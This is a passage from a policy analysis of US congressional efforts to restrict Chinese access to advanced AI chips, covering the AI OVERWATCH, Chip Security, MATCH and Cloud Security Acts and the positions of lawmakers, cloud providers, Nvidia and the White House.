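On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures under negotiation for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills in the defense package and that Scott's was the last approval they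 needed. His article relies partly on Bloomberg, which expected the negotiators to release the package within days.

| Bill | What it would do | Does it cover renting? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Yes, in overseas data centers |
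| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Not directly |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls | No |

BIS already normally refuses licenses to ship chips as powerful as Blackwells to China, so the ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first. Its main effect would be to bar the administration for 18 months from relaxing that policy, for example as part of a trade deal. The ban could also push more Chinese companies toward renting chips.

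That is presumably one reason the AI OVERWATCH Act also deals with remote access. Faisal reports that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. The November 2026 rule already restricts much of this use. But a later administration could withdraw a BIS rule by itself, while it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

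The Chip Security Act would help BIS find smuggled chips. It would do little about renting, because someone in Shanghai could be using a chip that a tracker correctly locates in Malaysia. The MATCH Act concerns China's ability to make its own chips, which could matter more than renting by 2030 if Rhodium Group's estimates are right. Moolenaar's SCALE Act, which he was promoting in June, is not one of the three bills.

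None of the three, as reporters describe them, would change the Stored Communications Act, so an American provider that suspected a customer in Singapore of fronting for a Chinese company would be in the same position as before. The remote access language might even make Gottheimer's exceptions more useful, as the November rule did, by giving providers more export regulations to comply with. But the reported language covers only data centers abroad, so unless the final text goes further, the 1,000 chips in Virginia would still be available to rent.

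Negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber has passed, so the Cloud Security Act could still have got into the final text, but it would have been difficult. If the chip bills needed the approval of the Banking Committee's chairman, a change to the Stored Communications Act would probably have needed approval from the leaders of both chambers' Judiciary Committees, and only a few weeks were left to get it.

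The defense bill was still waiting for a vote when Banks spoke at a defense forum in California that weekend. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), dated 7 December, reports that he urged the Senate to pass it without delay. Banks named McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts as the other senators with export control provisions in the bill.

### Supporters of tighter chip controls

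Gottheimer and Moolenaar are the clearest supporters of the Cloud Security Act. The other positions described here concern either chip controls in general or older plans to make cloud providers report on customers, so they only roughly indicate what the same people would think of this bill.

On the day Gottheimer filed his amendment, 22 people from think tanks and advocacy groups asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to put five export control measures into the defense bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) has signers from organizations including the Hudson Institute, the Heritage Foundation, the Council on Foreign Relations and Americans for Responsible Innovation. They mainly argued that AI depends on computing power more than on anything else, and that the American lead in chips is vulnerable to smuggling, renting,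 China's own chip production and the copying of American models.

| What the signers asked for | Result by early December |
|---|---|
| Tighter limits on chip sales, with review by Congress | In the reported agreement, through the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Limits on China's remote access to American computing power | Partly in the reported agreement |
| Location checks on exported chips | In the reported agreement, through the Chip Security Act |
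| Matching controls on allies' chipmaking equipment | In the reported agreement, through the MATCH Act |
| Penalties for copying American AI models through mass queries | Not among the three reported bills |

On renting, they wanted Congress to ban companies affiliated with China from using advanced American chips over a network. They also wanted know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers and clear powers to enforce the ban. They argued that remote access lets China train and run AI models "without importing a single chip", and cited the 2024 Reuters investigation that uncovered Shenzhen University's Amazon account as evidence.

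The Cloud Security Act would give them none of those three things. Gottheimer's January draft was closer to what they wanted, since it would at least have required identity checks. They might support the June version as a first step, because BIS cannot enforce a ban on customers it doesn't know about. But they might worry that Congress would pass a voluntary measure and consider the problem solved. The letter does not mention Gottheimer's proposal, and its request about renting cites the bill numbers of the Remote Access Security Act.

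Tighter controls have support in both parties. In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press President Trump on chip controls as he met Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren backs all three bills in the December agreement. Senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, which Banks called the most bipartisan he had ever attended.

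Banks also said that more than 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips, which slightly overstates the Ronald Reagan Institute survey he was using. In that survey, 57% favored strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. On a more general question, 64% said chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of American companies' sales. Neither question was about renting chips, and people who want to stop shipments to China may have no opinion on what cloud companies such as Amazon should report to the Commerce Department.

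### Cloud providers and privacy groups

The Cloud Security Act would affect American cloud providers more directly than any other businesses. Their trade groups opposed the reporting duty that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but they have less reason to oppose Gottheimer's bill, which would remove the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and leave reporting voluntary. The bill also comes close to the freer information sharing that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a critic of the 2024 proposal, wanted.

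Providers still have reasons to be wary. Foreign customers might trust them less if they could hand over records without a court order. Providers might also feel pressure to report even though the law didn't require it. Members of Congress could ask at a hearing why a company had not reported a customer that later turned out to be a front for the Chinese military. A later bill could then make reporting compulsory, since the legal obstacle would already be gone. A large provider might therefore prefer a narrower exception for license applications, which would protect it when it needs to name a customer and create less pressure to report at other times.

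The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Global Network Initiative also opposed the 2024 proposal, on privacy grounds. They would probably object less to a voluntary system, especially if the sponsors limited it to records. Their arguments could matter more in the Judiciary Committee than in a committee that mostly deals with China.

### Nvidia and other businesses

In 2025, Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia had White House support and that negotiators removed the measure from that year's defense bill. Supporters of the current chip bills also risk losing a provision late in negotiations.

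Nvidia's public position seems to have softened since. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

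Nvidia also has less Chinese business to lose than it once did. It has stopped selling H200s under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. But it still sells chips to neoclouds in places like Malaysia that rent them to Chinese customers, and a ban on remote access would cost it some of those sales. The reports that the Cloud Security Act would require from American cloud providers would cost Nvidia very little, so it has no obvious reason to spend money fighting the bill.

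The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also tried to influence the defense bill, writing to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Six weeks later Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a "clean" defense bill that would not harm the American AI chip industry. He objects to using the defense bill for chip policy at all, which would apply to Gottheimer's amendment as much as to Banks's bill.

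### The White House

The administration's record on chips is mixed. Besides helping Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, it has approved the sale of 880,000 AI chips to China, to buyers including companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that BIS had received applications for about 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. But the administration also issued the November rule, which restricts more renting than any earlier measure.

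In each of these decisions, the administration kept the power to change its mind. It reviews both H200 sales and large overseas rentals case by case. The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away part of that power, while the Cloud Security Act would leave it intact because the Commerce Department would receive the reports and decide how to respond. This suggests the White House would find Gottheimer's bill easier to accept than Banks's. It might still dislike repeated reports about Chinese customers during trade talks, particularly if Congress asked to see them.

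Senators voted in early December to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not attend a hearing on 17 December about Nvidia chips in China, according to a headline on the site that carried Faisal's article. The Megaspeed affair has made many members of Congress doubt that the Commerce Department acts quickly on what it knows. This is awkward for the Cloud Security Act, which would send information only to the department and rely on the department to use it.

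### When the 119th Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law expires then. If H.R. 9546 is still in the Judiciary Committee, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, with a new bill number, committee referral and list of cosponsors. The Remote Access Security Act faces the same deadline. The House passed it with 369 votes in January 2026, but if it has not become law by the deadline, the new House would have to pass it again.

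In theory, Congress could still pass the Cloud Security Act in December. The House can skip the committee stage for a bill with two-thirds support, and the Senate can pass one without a recorded vote if no senator objects. But a single senator with privacy concerns could block the Senate shortcut, and leaders would have little time to negotiate.

Reintroducing the bill would be easy. Members can file the same text on the first day of the new Congress or correct its drafting first, and another defense bill will come through the House in mid-2027. The sponsors may also have better evidence by then. Under the November rule, data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale need licenses by 17 February. If American providers cannot name a customer in their applications without breaking the Stored Communications Act, Gottheimer could show the Judiciary Committee a real example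 of the problem.
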